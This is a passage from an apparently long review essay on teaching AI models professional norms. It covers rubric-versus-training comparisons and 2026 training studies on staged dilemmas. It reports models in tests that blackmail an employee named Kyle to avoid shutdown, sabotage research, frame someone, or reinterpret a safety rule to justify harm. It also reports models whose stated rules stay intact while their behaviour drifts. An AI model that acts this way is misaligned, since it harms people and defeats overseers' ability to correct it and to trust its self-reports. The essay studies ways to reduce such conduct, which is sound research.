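The directly trained model could also do better by relying on spurious cues. For example, a joke posted at a busy hour gets more votes, and a news agency's formatting left in a press release may reveal that a newspaper picked it up. The researchers listed between 22 and 70 such cues for each of 12 tasks.

The researchers looked for misleading criteria in several ways. If a criterion about storytelling still predicted the votes after they scrambled the words, it was probably measuring length or vocabulary. They also compared texts of the same length, where a criterion that no longer predicted the votes was probably measuring length. A language model then classified each suspect criterion as concerning either the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared. To check the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of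 popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected it.

They deleted some cues from the texts, and for others they compared texts that were alike on those cues. For the rest, they subtracted the part of the model's score that the cues could predict. This last correction lowers the directly trained model's AUC on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737.

### How much the criteria recovered

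"Shared preference" here means the part of people's choices that the directly trained model could predict. Written criteria and programmed checks together recovered at least 85% of it in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Humour was at the top of the lower range, though the researchers had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. These figures describe whole fields, and single tasks vary more. In software, for example, the criteria missed 28% of what predicted whether a project would accept a proposed change.

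The calculation for story upvotes uses the scores of 0.665 for the criteria and 0.792 for direct training. The gap is 0.127. Since guessing already scores 0.5, the share recovered is

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=\frac{0.165}{0.292}\approx57\%$$

Spangher and colleagues report this share, so their shares use the score from before the final correction for spurious cues. With their corrected score of 0.737, the criteria recover 70%. Adding the other methods' criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones raises the criteria's score to 0.712, which changes the share again.

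| Directly trained model | Original criteria (0.665) | Enlarged criteria (0.712) |
|---|---|---|
| Before final correction (0.792) | 57% | 73% |
| After final correction (0.737) | 70% | 89% |

The bottom row puts the directly trained model at a disadvantage, because the spurious cues were subtracted only from its score. Spangher and colleagues also call the correction deliberately conservative. Longer stories may be better, in which case subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality. In another check on the same stories, they added the directly trained model's score to a model that already used the criteria scores and the spurious cues, and the AUC rose by 0.099. Some gap on stories therefore looks real, but it could be much smaller than 43%.

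The evidence is weaker elsewhere. After the final correction, direct training still outperformed the criteria on only 3 of 13 tasks. Adding criteria from three more automated methods reduced the average gap across 13 tasks from 38% of shared preference to 21%, even without any correction to the directly trained model. A good expert might write criteria that narrow the gap further.

Two people read texts that the criteria had underrated and often found them clear, surprising or novel. Novelty depends on what else exists, so a criterion applied to one text at a time may miss it. In a test on academic citations, the researchers gave the criteria model information about how similar papers had fared. Its AUC rose from 0.627 to 0.746, closing almost half the gap to the directly trained model's 0.884. This information resembles what a prosecutor knows from having seen how colleagues handled the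 last ten thefts. The same kind of information helped much less with stories and not at all with jokes.

The link between larger gaps and larger numbers of judges may have little to do with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of judges mostly reflects the type of decision. Crowds vote, a few reviewers accept or reject, and one editor picks a winner. On some tasks the model even has to predict the number of people, since a story's upvotes show how many people voted for it. Comparing the types of decision may still be useful, because criteria did best on experts' selections and worst on crowd votes, and one prosecutor's charging decision is more like an editor's selection than a crowd vote.

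### What the gap changes in practice

A developer who uses a model to choose between responses needs to know whether a gap in AUC leads to worse choices. Spangher and colleagues measured this as *selection regret*. Each model picks one text from a group of competing texts, such as the answers to one question. Regret is how much more often the directly trained model picked a text that people had preferred.

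On 992 mathematics questions, the directly trained model picked the accepted answer 56.8% of the time and the criteria model 50.1%, compared with 42.4% for random picking. On 523 story prompts, the figures were 72.8%, 66.7% and 54.2%. Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks, but many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. For the three peer-review tasks, regret only restates the difference in AUC. The criteria model did clearly better on readers' favourite captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, where neither model could see the cartoon.

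The researchers then tested how the models rank newly written text. For each of 402 prompts, they mixed stories written by language models with stories written by people. The directly trained model's top-ranked story placed, on average, 26 percentile points above the middle of the criteria model's ranking. The criteria model's top-ranked story placed 22 points above the middle of the directly trained model's ranking. The researchers found a similar difference for jokes, but none for answers to mathematics questions.

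Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting text by written criteria loses some of the unstated preference. For one prompt about a necromancer, the model that used written criteria chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, full of dialogue and rising tension. The directly trained model chose a first-person account with no dialogue and a strong voice.

This is weak evidence about what people would prefer, because nobody judged the new stories. The criteria model also picked a human-written story for 74% of the prompts, compared with 55% for the directly trained model, although only a quarter of the stories were human-written. That doesn't fit the worry that written criteria push models towards typical machine prose. Training a model against the criteria would be a better test, and the researchers left that for later work.

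### Whether a rule can carry more than the data

Spangher and colleagues expected direct training to win for a mathematical reason, the data-processing inequality. Let *N* be the norm, *D* the recorded decisions and *S* a written summary of them. If the writer of the summary used nothing but the decisions, then

$$I(N;S)\le I(N;D)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising can lose information about the norm but can't create it. By the same argument, a formula can't carry more than the text that it condenses.

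The condition doesn't hold when an expert writes the rule. Twenty recorded consultations with patients who all wanted to hear everything are consistent with both the patient-led norm and the full-disclosure norm. The oncologist can specify the patient-led norm by writing "find out how much the patient wants to know, and stop there", because she draws on her whole career, including patients missing from the sample. The inequality still implies that a model with both her rule and her decisions has at least as much information as a model with either alone, which favours using them together.

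Even the criteria in this experiment don't quite meet the condition. Some came from a collection that people had written for other purposes, and the judge interpreted all of them using knowledge from its pretraining. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the experiment, as legal experts have done elsewhere, so the results measure what automated searches can put into words.

The inequality also concerns the information in the data, which may be more than a model can learn from them. The photographs of chicks contained everything a beginner needed, yet beginners still did far better after a minute of reading. Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they varied the amount of training data on two tasks that involved predicting which answers would win a reward on question-and-answer sites. With about 2,400 examples, direct training had no detectable advantage over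 the criteria and known spurious cues. With about 19,000, it added 0.013 on one task and 0.006 on the other. A hospital with only a few hundred recorded consultations may also see no detectable advantage from direct training.

### From preferred texts to proper conduct

Spangher and colleagues' criteria fail to reproduce part of what a trained model learned. They have good reason not to call this gap tacit knowledge, because although they have tested many other explanations, they haven't shown that people hold the missing part as unstated knowledge. It could include criteria nobody tried or spurious cues nobody caught.

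Upvoting a story also differs from the choices that professional norms govern, because readers upvote stories they enjoy. A doctor may have to say something that no patient would want to hear, and whether she says it properly depends on what she knows about that patient, which a transcript may not record.

Some tasks come closer to professional conduct, such as US officials' decisions about whether to respond to public comments on a proposed regulation and whether to change the rule. The criteria recovered 88% of shared preference for responses and 85% for changes, and the enlarged criteria matched direct training on changes. But direct training scored only 0.636 on changes. Both models had learned very little about why agencies amend their rules, so the 85% recovery is not much of an achievement.

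In academic review, experts shared something that neither model had found. On papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, the criteria scored 0.668 and direct training 0.777. Spangher and colleagues scored 0.881 by predicting each decision from the average recommendation of half the paper's reviewers. Reviewers have an unfair advantage because they influence the decision, but their higher score suggests that the measured gap between the criteria and direct training can leave out some of what experts know.

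A task on patent examiners' decisions, with more than half a million applications, would have been especially relevant. The researchers withdrew it after discovering that they had given the models the reference an examiner had cited only for applications with one of the two outcomes. The models could use that difference to predict the outcome without learning anything about an examiner's judgement.

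Forum moderators' decisions to remove posts are perhaps the closest match, because a moderator judges whether someone has broken a community's norms. On decisions pooled across four Reddit communities, the criteria scored 0.606 and direct training 0.889, one of the largest gaps in the data. Criteria fitted to a single community, r/books, scored 0.837. Much of what seemed impossible to put into words across the four communities may have been disagreement between them about what to allow. The same could happen if a developer pooled charging decisions from offices with different practices. A separate guideline for each office might then capture much of what a national one misses.

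## Training experiments that compare demonstrations, reasons and written principles

Spangher and colleagues tested how well written criteria predict people's choices, but they did not train a model to act on them. In 2026 several other groups trained copies of the same model on different material, such as examples of good conduct, examples with reasons, and documents describing the conduct, and compared how the copies behaved. In every experiment somebody had written the norm down before training began, so the experiments compare ways of teaching norms that people can already state.

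### Refusing to blackmail, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and reads that an employee, Kyle, is about to shut it down. It also reads that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In two more dilemmas, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

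To teach the model by demonstration, the researchers had Claude respond to scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 responses in which it avoided misconduct, and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell to 15%, a small improvement given that every example showed correct conduct in nearly the same situation.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt Claude used to write the examples, asking it to think carefully about the role of AI, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against a rule it found unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses still resisted the temptation but reasoned more about ethics, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the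 difference.

The experiment compared a little ethical reasoning with a lot, because the original responses also contained some. In one of the new responses, a model with a reason to alter performance data lists its obligations, points out that the change would falsify records, and plans to object through proper channels. One of the original responses is mostly about a damaged ship's propeller and a rival system that staff had suggested sabotaging, but in it the model also refuses and says that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions may also have changed the model's conduct, for instance by making it more open with the people it worked for.

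The researchers had switched off the model's private thinking, so all this reasoning appeared in the response that a user would see. An expert could write the same kind of explanation beside a transcript.

### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

Training on scenarios very close to the test hadn't improved behaviour on broader checks, so Kutasov and colleagues also built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

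In one conversation, picked at random, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to let software act against hackers without human approval. Staff currently have to approve any action that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new threshold, saying that the choice depends on details of the grid it doesn't have and belongs with the people responsible for the service. It suggests finding out what went wrong in the earlier accident and asks whether staff could approve actions faster.

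Training on three million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced misconduct in the blackmail test and related tests to about 1%. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens to get the same result from scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best on the broader checks.

They made the advice in six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution into sections.
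2. For these sections, generate situations in which a user wants help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve that message, for instance by cutting background that no real user would supply.
5. Have Claude answer, with instructions in the prompt that encourage it to follow the constitution.
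6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Without step 4, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than before any of this training, even though the answers from step 5 were already advice written under instructions to follow the constitution. Explanations evidently have to be good to reduce misconduct much, but the rewrite may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

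Step 6 also brings a written rule into the examples. The trained model never saw the constitution in this experiment, but it learned from answers that another copy of Claude had corrected while consulting that text.

### Documents, stories and explained rules

A developer can also train a model on documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues generated such documents, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, and added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In models that otherwise had only general chat training, this midtraining reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not target blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention blackmail tests.

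Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories describe undramatic events, such as a difficult conversation with a user. They narrate a character's thoughts as well as its actions, so they are close to demonstrations with reasons, even though the model is trained on them as documents.

Kutasov and colleagues also turned documents into questions and answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the questions and answers. The researchers suspect that models already learn facts from documents, whereas training on a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may also teach them that assistants make things up.

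Li and colleagues tested documents and demonstrations separately and together, using dilemmas like Kyle's. Their documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. Before this training, two models with 32 billion weights misbehaved 68% and 54% of the time. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the reasoning behind each response lowered these figures to 48% and 14%. Midtraining on the documents before fine-tuning lowered them to 5% and 7%. Midtraining on the documents and then fine-tuning on conversations without the reasoning also worked better than only fine-tuning on conversations with it, so the reasons don't have to accompany each example. But with far more conversations, up to 80,000, fine-tuning with the reasoning matched the combined training on one of the models.

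The researchers also compared three versions of a written guideline, all containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reason for each rule, and one used the same amount of extra text to divide each rule into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Some models trained on the bare rules also reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one model, explanations reduced the rate of this misuse from 20% to 2%, while subrules reduced it only to 12%.

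Other groups found more varied results. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) tried a similar sequence on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and found that the conversations instilled the desired traits, including in unfamiliar situations. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated Li and colleagues' cheese experiment on six models to test whether documents and cheese conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve comparisons, six showed a clear extra effect, one a marginal effect and five none. The documents alone often shifted the model's attitudes, whatever it then learned about cheese.

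### A charter for trading ships

Baines and colleagues then built a stricter test. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews, so that no model could have read about its rules in pretraining. Some models learned from documents that clerks follow a charter. A crew qualifies for a run if

- its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty,
- it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and
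- it holds any specialty that the run requires.

Among the qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lower registry rank. The charter never mentions money. Other models were trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, and a control group was trained on unrelated text.

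All the models then learned the job from the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the demonstrations fit both norms equally well. When the researchers tested the models on cases where the norms disagree, the documents a model had read largely determined which norm it followed. The largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. The control model followed the charter 37% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time.

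Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the norms disagreed and the clerk followed the norm that was not in the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 82% of the time. Using five times as much document text barely helped, since a model midtrained on a billion tokens still followed the charter only 17% of the time.

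The profit model didn't fully reverse, although Baines and colleagues describe a reversal in both directions. It chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and the charter's crew in 38%. A control model given the same 164 charter-following cases chose the charter's crew 77% of the time, so the documents about profit still had considerable influence.

The reported length of the 164 cases varies between 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. At a reported 300 to 1,200 tokens per demonstration, the total would be between about 49,000 and 197,000. Training adjusted the weights only on the clerk's answers, which make up about 2% of that total. A few thousand tokens at most therefore undid the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

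The 164 altered cases are only 2% of the demonstrations, but they are all of the evidence that separates the two norms, because the other 8,028 demonstrations fit both. The altered cases also all favour the same norm. A set of charging files could have the same problem if prosecutors followed their guidance in routine cases but gave in to pressure in most of the few cases where the guidance mattered. Most of the documents' influence also disappeared when the evidence was mixed, with a tenth of the demonstrations favouring the charter, a tenth favouring profit and the rest fitting both.

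The effect also appears in Li and colleagues' setting, though more gradually. Baines and colleagues rebuilt that experiment and replaced 2% of the good responses with bad ones. On one model, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining on the documents it was 65%, so midtraining still reduced misconduct substantially. At 20% bad responses, misconduct reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

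Questioning the model didn't reveal the change. After the charter model had switched to cheap crews, it still answered questions about the clauses as accurately as before, recited them when asked how it would choose, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often. A hospital that checked a model by asking it how a doctor should break bad news could likewise miss a change in how the model breaks bad news itself.

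### Rules nobody demonstrated

Developers cannot demonstrate every situation, so they hope a model will also follow the parts of written guidance that it has never seen demonstrated. Baines and colleagues tested this with demonstrations that applied only five of the seven clauses. The two held-out rules, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals, appeared in the documents but never decided a case in fine-tuning.

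This time every demonstration followed the charter, even when doing so cost more. All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, including the control models that had never read about the charter. On rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53% and the score of a 27-billion-weight model from 26% to 37%, but neither model followed these rules reliably.

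Even that overstates what description can do, because about half the documents worked through a case. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the held-out rules with descriptions of the same total length, the benefit shrank. In one memo with a worked case, for example, four crews tie on the earlier criteria, so the run goes to the crew with four deferrals. Its descriptive counterpart explains the same tie-break and why it exists, with a brief illustration but no full case.

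Baines and colleagues say that the gain shrank "by a factor of" 0.73 for the largest model and 0.35 for the smaller one, which could mean either the share lost or the share that remained. The largest model would score about 28% if 73% of the gain was lost and about 44% if 73% remained. The smaller model would score about 33% if 35% was lost and about 30% if 35% remained.

In a related experiment on a model with 12 billion parameters, the researchers removed the worked cases for all seven clauses, then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations consistent with both norms.

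| Documents | Followed the charter |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Charter, with worked cases | 65% |
| Charter, descriptions only | 37% |

Descriptions alone kept about a third of the gain. For the profit norm, removing the worked cases barely changed the share of choices that went to the cheapest crew, from 81% to 79%. "Choose the cheapest" is a single step, whereas the charter takes up to seven, so worked cases may matter most when a model must apply several parts of a norm in order. The model also leaned towards cheap crews to begin with, which left less room for the documents to change its choices.

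In a second invented setting, demonstrating some rules made models less likely to use the others. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language, and fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its odd rules but not four others. On problems designed to call for the held-out rules, the largest model used them about 75% of the time before fine-tuning and about 50% after the longer round. It often found workarounds, such as multiplying matrices by hand instead of using the new operator. This suggests that models may also learn from what the examples leave out.

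### Training that comes afterwards

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, and studies of its effects seem to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues applied it to four versions of a small Claude model. The versions that had first been trained on constitution documents kept their advantage and continued to improve.

Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, rewarding a model for correct assignments in cases where the charter and profit favored the same choice. They report that the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% with ordinary fine-tuning on these cases, although their full results show 40%, compared with 20% for the control. With reinforcement learning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. When allowed to think before answering, the model often used the charter to narrow the options,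 sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some clauses or ignored them.

This difference is at least partly due to the rewards. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless conduct, which the constitution also favours. Baines and colleagues gave the same reward whichever norm the model followed, so training could strengthen whatever already produced right answers, and comparing prices is easier than applying seven clauses. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also found that the effects of midtraining tended to fade during later reasoning training, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

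Even harmless later training can weaken a norm. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further fine-tuned two of Li and colleagues' finished models on ordinary questions and answers. At the worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations with reasons had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one trained on the documents first had lost 39%. They ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that documents can make a norm more durable even when a model learns it mostly from demonstrations.

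### A sentence about boxes

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether reasons help with a much simpler behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it for other things, such as gift ideas and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers, apparently because it had learned to box answers only in mathematics. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5% of them.

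The sentence is a short written rule, since it gives no reason for boxing anything, so the experiment shows what happens when a rule accompanies each example. The effect occurs partly because a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to box them. This can't be the full explanation, because the effect persisted when the sentence appeared at different places in the response.

In a further control, the researchers replaced the rule with a neutral sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates between about 21% and 45%, and nobody has explained why. Only the rule brought the rate close to 100%, but comparing it only with no sentence at all would have overstated the effect of its content.

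The same researchers then taught a model to give weight to animal suffering, using three versions of the same advice. The first, written by another model, included this concern. The second made the reasons more explicit, and the third kept the practical recommendations but replaced most of the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. The first two versions had a stronger effect on new questions than the third. In a test with a self-preservation trait, the most explicit reasons had the strongest effect, although the comparison responses still contained arguments for keeping the model running. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of a reason's content, because every version gave reasons of some kind.

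Training on explanations also lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions. The score fell from about 73% to 67–69% when the model had written the explanations itself, and to 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or a Claude model had written them. However, the model's own explanations taught the traits less strongly. An oncologist's notes would also be unlike the model's own writing, so a developer should check for a similar loss. In Li and colleagues' setting, de la Fuente and Conmy avoided most of this loss by mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions from the start of training, as about 23% of the examples. Adding such answers only at the end restored the science score but erased much of the desired conduct.

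### Norms supplied with the question

Developers can put norms in a model's prompt instead of training them into its weights. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one model to write down the cultural norms relevant to a question and another, which they left unchanged, to answer with those norms in its prompt. When asked about sunscreen for a trip, for example, the second model also advised on suitable clothing.

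The researchers trained the norm-writing model on 1,290 examples based on statements about customs in 124 countries and regions. Each example described a situation in which someone was about to act, had followed a custom or had broken it, and the model had to infer the custom. For comparison, they taught the answering model by demonstration, fine-tuning it on the same situations paired with good responses that a teacher model had written using the norms.

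Answers to 483 questions from a test called SafeWorld were scored on coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is how many answers contained at least one claim that matched the expected norm. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that matched the expected norm.

| What the answering model received | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 52.4% | 31.7% |
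| The question and three norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Norms from a model of its own size, without special training | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| Norms from the trained, larger model | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain in coverage came from having a model write out the relevant norms first, even when the model had no special training. Merely supplying norms from the training examples didn't help. Ryle's poor chess player had the same difficulty with his maxims, and a model can overcome some of it by selecting a norm and adapting it to the case at hand.

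Two people checked answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which method had produced them. They also found higher coverage with the trained norm-writer (73%) than with fine-tuning (55%). The norm-writer's advantage in faithfulness was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. An untrained norm-writer that saw three examples did about as well as the trained one.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations did better than supplying the norms on one measure, scoring 34.9% for faithfulness against 28.1% on a second set of questions. Both measures, faithfulness and coverage, favour answers that state a norm explicitly. People with good manners usually follow a custom without mentioning it, but a doctor who told a patient that it was customary to pause at this point would score well for coverage.

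### Why reasons helped and descriptions fell short

The studies seem to disagree about written principles partly because they changed different things.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, staged dilemmas | Every example resists the temptation | How much ethical reasoning the response contains |
| Li and colleagues, guidelines | Five rules and the amount of training text | Whether the guideline adds explanations, subrules or nothing |
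| Baines and colleagues, charter | The charter and the demonstrations | Whether the documents work through cases |
| de la Fuente and Conmy, boxes | The problems and the boxed answers | Whether a rule, a neutral sentence or nothing accompanies them |
| Zhang and colleagues, customs | The question and the original answering model | Whether the model learns from example responses or receives the norms in its prompt |

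None of these experiments directly compared a long written guideline with the same amount of demonstrations of expert conduct. But their results fit a fairly simple account, in which a norm affects a model's behavior most reliably when the model considers the norm while deciding what to do.

A model can refer to a norm supplied in its prompt while it answers. A demonstration with reasons trains the model to write the relevant consideration into its answer, where it can affect the words that follow. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the blackmail test went through five options and explained what was wrong with threatening Kyle before it accepted the shutdown. Descriptions in midtraining give a model the same information but no practice in using it. Baines and colleagues' demonstrations then trained the model to answer with only the name of a crew, so it could not apply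 the seven clauses in writing.

One of their smaller experiments supports this account. Reminding charter-trained models in the prompt to act as an AI clerk, or to follow the charter by name, did not noticeably help, but listing the charter's rules in the prompt did. The models could evidently apply the rules, at least much of the time, but did not do so on their own.

Worked cases also help because they show which facts in a file a clause refers to and what to do once it applies. A description leaves the model to work that out. Li and colleagues' documents were effective even though the demonstrations included no reasoning, but their norm, not harming others to protect oneself, was simpler to apply because it didn't require checking a list of tie-breaks.

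The account has weak points. It doesn't obviously explain the neutral sentence about a larger set of problems. Baines and colleagues also added phrases to their demonstrations saying that the clerk had completed the assignment under the charter, and these made little difference. Such phrases hardly count as reasons, though, since they don't mention the fact that decided the case. And the model that quoted the charter before choosing the cheap crew had stated at least part of the norm and still didn't follow it.

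### Norms that somebody had already written

These experiments reveal little about norms that experts can't state, because the researchers never had to discover one. A short program can compute the right crew for every case from the trading charter, so the charter is a thin rule in Daston's terms, very different from bedside tact. The constitution is much thicker, but Claude could still consult its text while rewriting the advice. The norm in the blackmail test wasn't obscure either. A model that misbehaved in the test said its plan could be considered blackmail, then went ahead because the stakes were high. It knew the norm but lacked a settled tendency to act on it.

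For breaking bad news, the final rewrite would need a different editor, because a model given only SPIKES would miss the parts of the norm that SPIKES leaves out. An oncologist could rewrite the answer using her own judgement and explain her changes, but her explanations would probably have gaps, as the surgeons' did. Those gaps could matter a great deal, since weak explanations left misconduct at 19% and good ones reduced it to 1%.

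Testing would also change for tacit norms. Baines and colleagues could hold out a clause because they had a complete list of clauses. For a tacit norm, a developer can only hold out a kind of case, for instance by training a model on oncology consultations and testing it on news from an ultrasound scan. Experienced obstetricians would have to judge the result because no program can score it. So far, only a few small studies have used experts in a similar way.

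## Training experiments that use experts' own judgments

Only a few small experiments have trained models on experts' judgments about matters that no rule settles. The main ones, on business proposals and fiction, test whether a model learns more from what experts decided or from what the experts later said about their decisions.

### Nine judges of business proposals

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model score business proposals as a particular expert would. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, had scored proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Computer systems had generated the proposals from patents. The team later sent each expert a questionnaire about their background, how they scored each dimension, and why they would give certain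 scores to a few example proposals.

The researchers used the 2024 model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights. They gave it the task description alone, added some of the expert's scored proposals to the prompt, or fine-tuned it on those proposals. They also tried model editing, which directly changes a small part of the weights, as in the experiment that changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower. Each edit combined an example with the expert's background, either alone, with the expert's stated criteria, or with both the criteria and the explanations of example scores.

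The test used 438 proposals, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Expert | Prompt alone | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | Editing, background | Editing, plus criteria | Editing, plus criteria and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 | 29 | 26 |
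| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 18 | 22 |
| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 24 |

Examples of an expert's scores helped, and fine-tuning on them helped most on average. But adding the expert's stated criteria to an edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for expert D, and raised it by two points for expert A. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' scores depend partly on tacit knowledge and trade-offs that their stated criteria leave out.

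Most of the drops are small, however. C's percentages fit a drop of one correct answer out of 43 when the criteria were added, from 10 to 9, and F's fit a drop of one out of 124, from 35 to 34. Only G's drop is large, from 32% to 18%. The columns also may not be strictly comparable. C's fine-tuning score is impossible with 43 cases but fits 16 correct out of 55, so the researchers may have tested the methods on different cases. The editing column averages 29%, although no fixed number of edits averaged more than 25%, which suggests that the column shows the result for whichever number of edits worked best for each expert.

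The experts also described their criteria after they had finished scoring, so they may have been giving after-the-fact reasons. When the researchers asked them to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores. But if it is typical, a model that matches an expert's scores a third of the time does nearly as well as the expert would when rescoring the same proposals.

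The low accuracy also makes the results hard to interpret. On innovativeness, the need for the product and competitive advantage, the edited models averaged between 4% and 10% accuracy. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match the expert's score 10% of the time, so the models were probably giving scores that were consistently too high or too low. Much of the benefit of examples could therefore have come from learning which scores an expert tends to give, rather than how the expert judges a proposal. To check this, researchers could calculate how often a model would match an expert if it always gave that expert's most common score.

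The researchers never put the stated criteria in a prompt, which is how most people would use them. Zhang and colleagues got good results by supplying cultural norms that way. Training a paragraph of criteria into a small model's weights is a much harder test than prompting with it, so the experiment supports using an expert's examples more strongly than it counts against using an expert's rules.

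### Questioning an expert about one decision

A questionnaire can't follow up a vague answer. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, propose an interview that can, designed to produce demonstrations with reasons for training models. Zou asks the questions and Xu is the expert, in their case on fiction. The interview works as follows:

1. The two choose one of the expert's decisions and discuss it aloud, because experts tend to tidy away their doubts when they write.
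2. The questioner listens for conclusions that arrive without their intermediate steps and asks for those steps.
3. At a natural pause, the questioner changes an assumption that the expert has relied on but not mentioned, and asks whether the conclusion would still hold.
4. The questioner decides when to stop, since an expert would stop as soon as the answer felt obvious. Going on too long also does harm, because the expert starts inventing justifications.
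5. They transcribe the recording and divide it into separate judgements, removing small talk but keeping hesitations and changes of mind.

Suppose a prosecutor says she charged the fifteen-year-old because it was the teenager's sixth theft. The questioner might ask whether she would have done the same if the shop had belonged to a supermarket chain. If she says no, the owner's vulnerability mattered more than her explanation suggested. Zou and Xu think that in law and medicine the questioner needs moderate knowledge of the field, enough to tell whether the expert is reciting a rule or using discretion.

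Zou and Xu compared 20 explanations from these conversations with 20 that Xu wrote alone on the same topics. Three language models scored both sets from 1 to 5 without being told which was which. The conversations scored 4.80 for natural reasoning and the written explanations 1.30. But the scoring guide defined natural reasoning as hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction, which the editors of the transcripts had deliberately kept. The interviews brought no gain on the measure closest to their purpose, whether the explanations stated premises that experts usually take for granted. Conversation scored 2.85 on this and writing 2.88. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring guide may have missed a difference and that an expert as good as Xu leaves out less when writing alone. They also note that neither of them had trained in this kind of questioning.

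In *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), the same pair fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 100 of these explanations. They tested it on 20 questions, each offering a better and a worse way to continue a story. For each option they calculated *I*, which measures how strongly the story so far points to that option, and then

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{better}}-I_{\text{worse}}$$

Training raised the average Δ*I* from 14.37 to 23.94. There was no significant change on 20 factual questions of the same form, which suggests that training affected literary judgement in particular.

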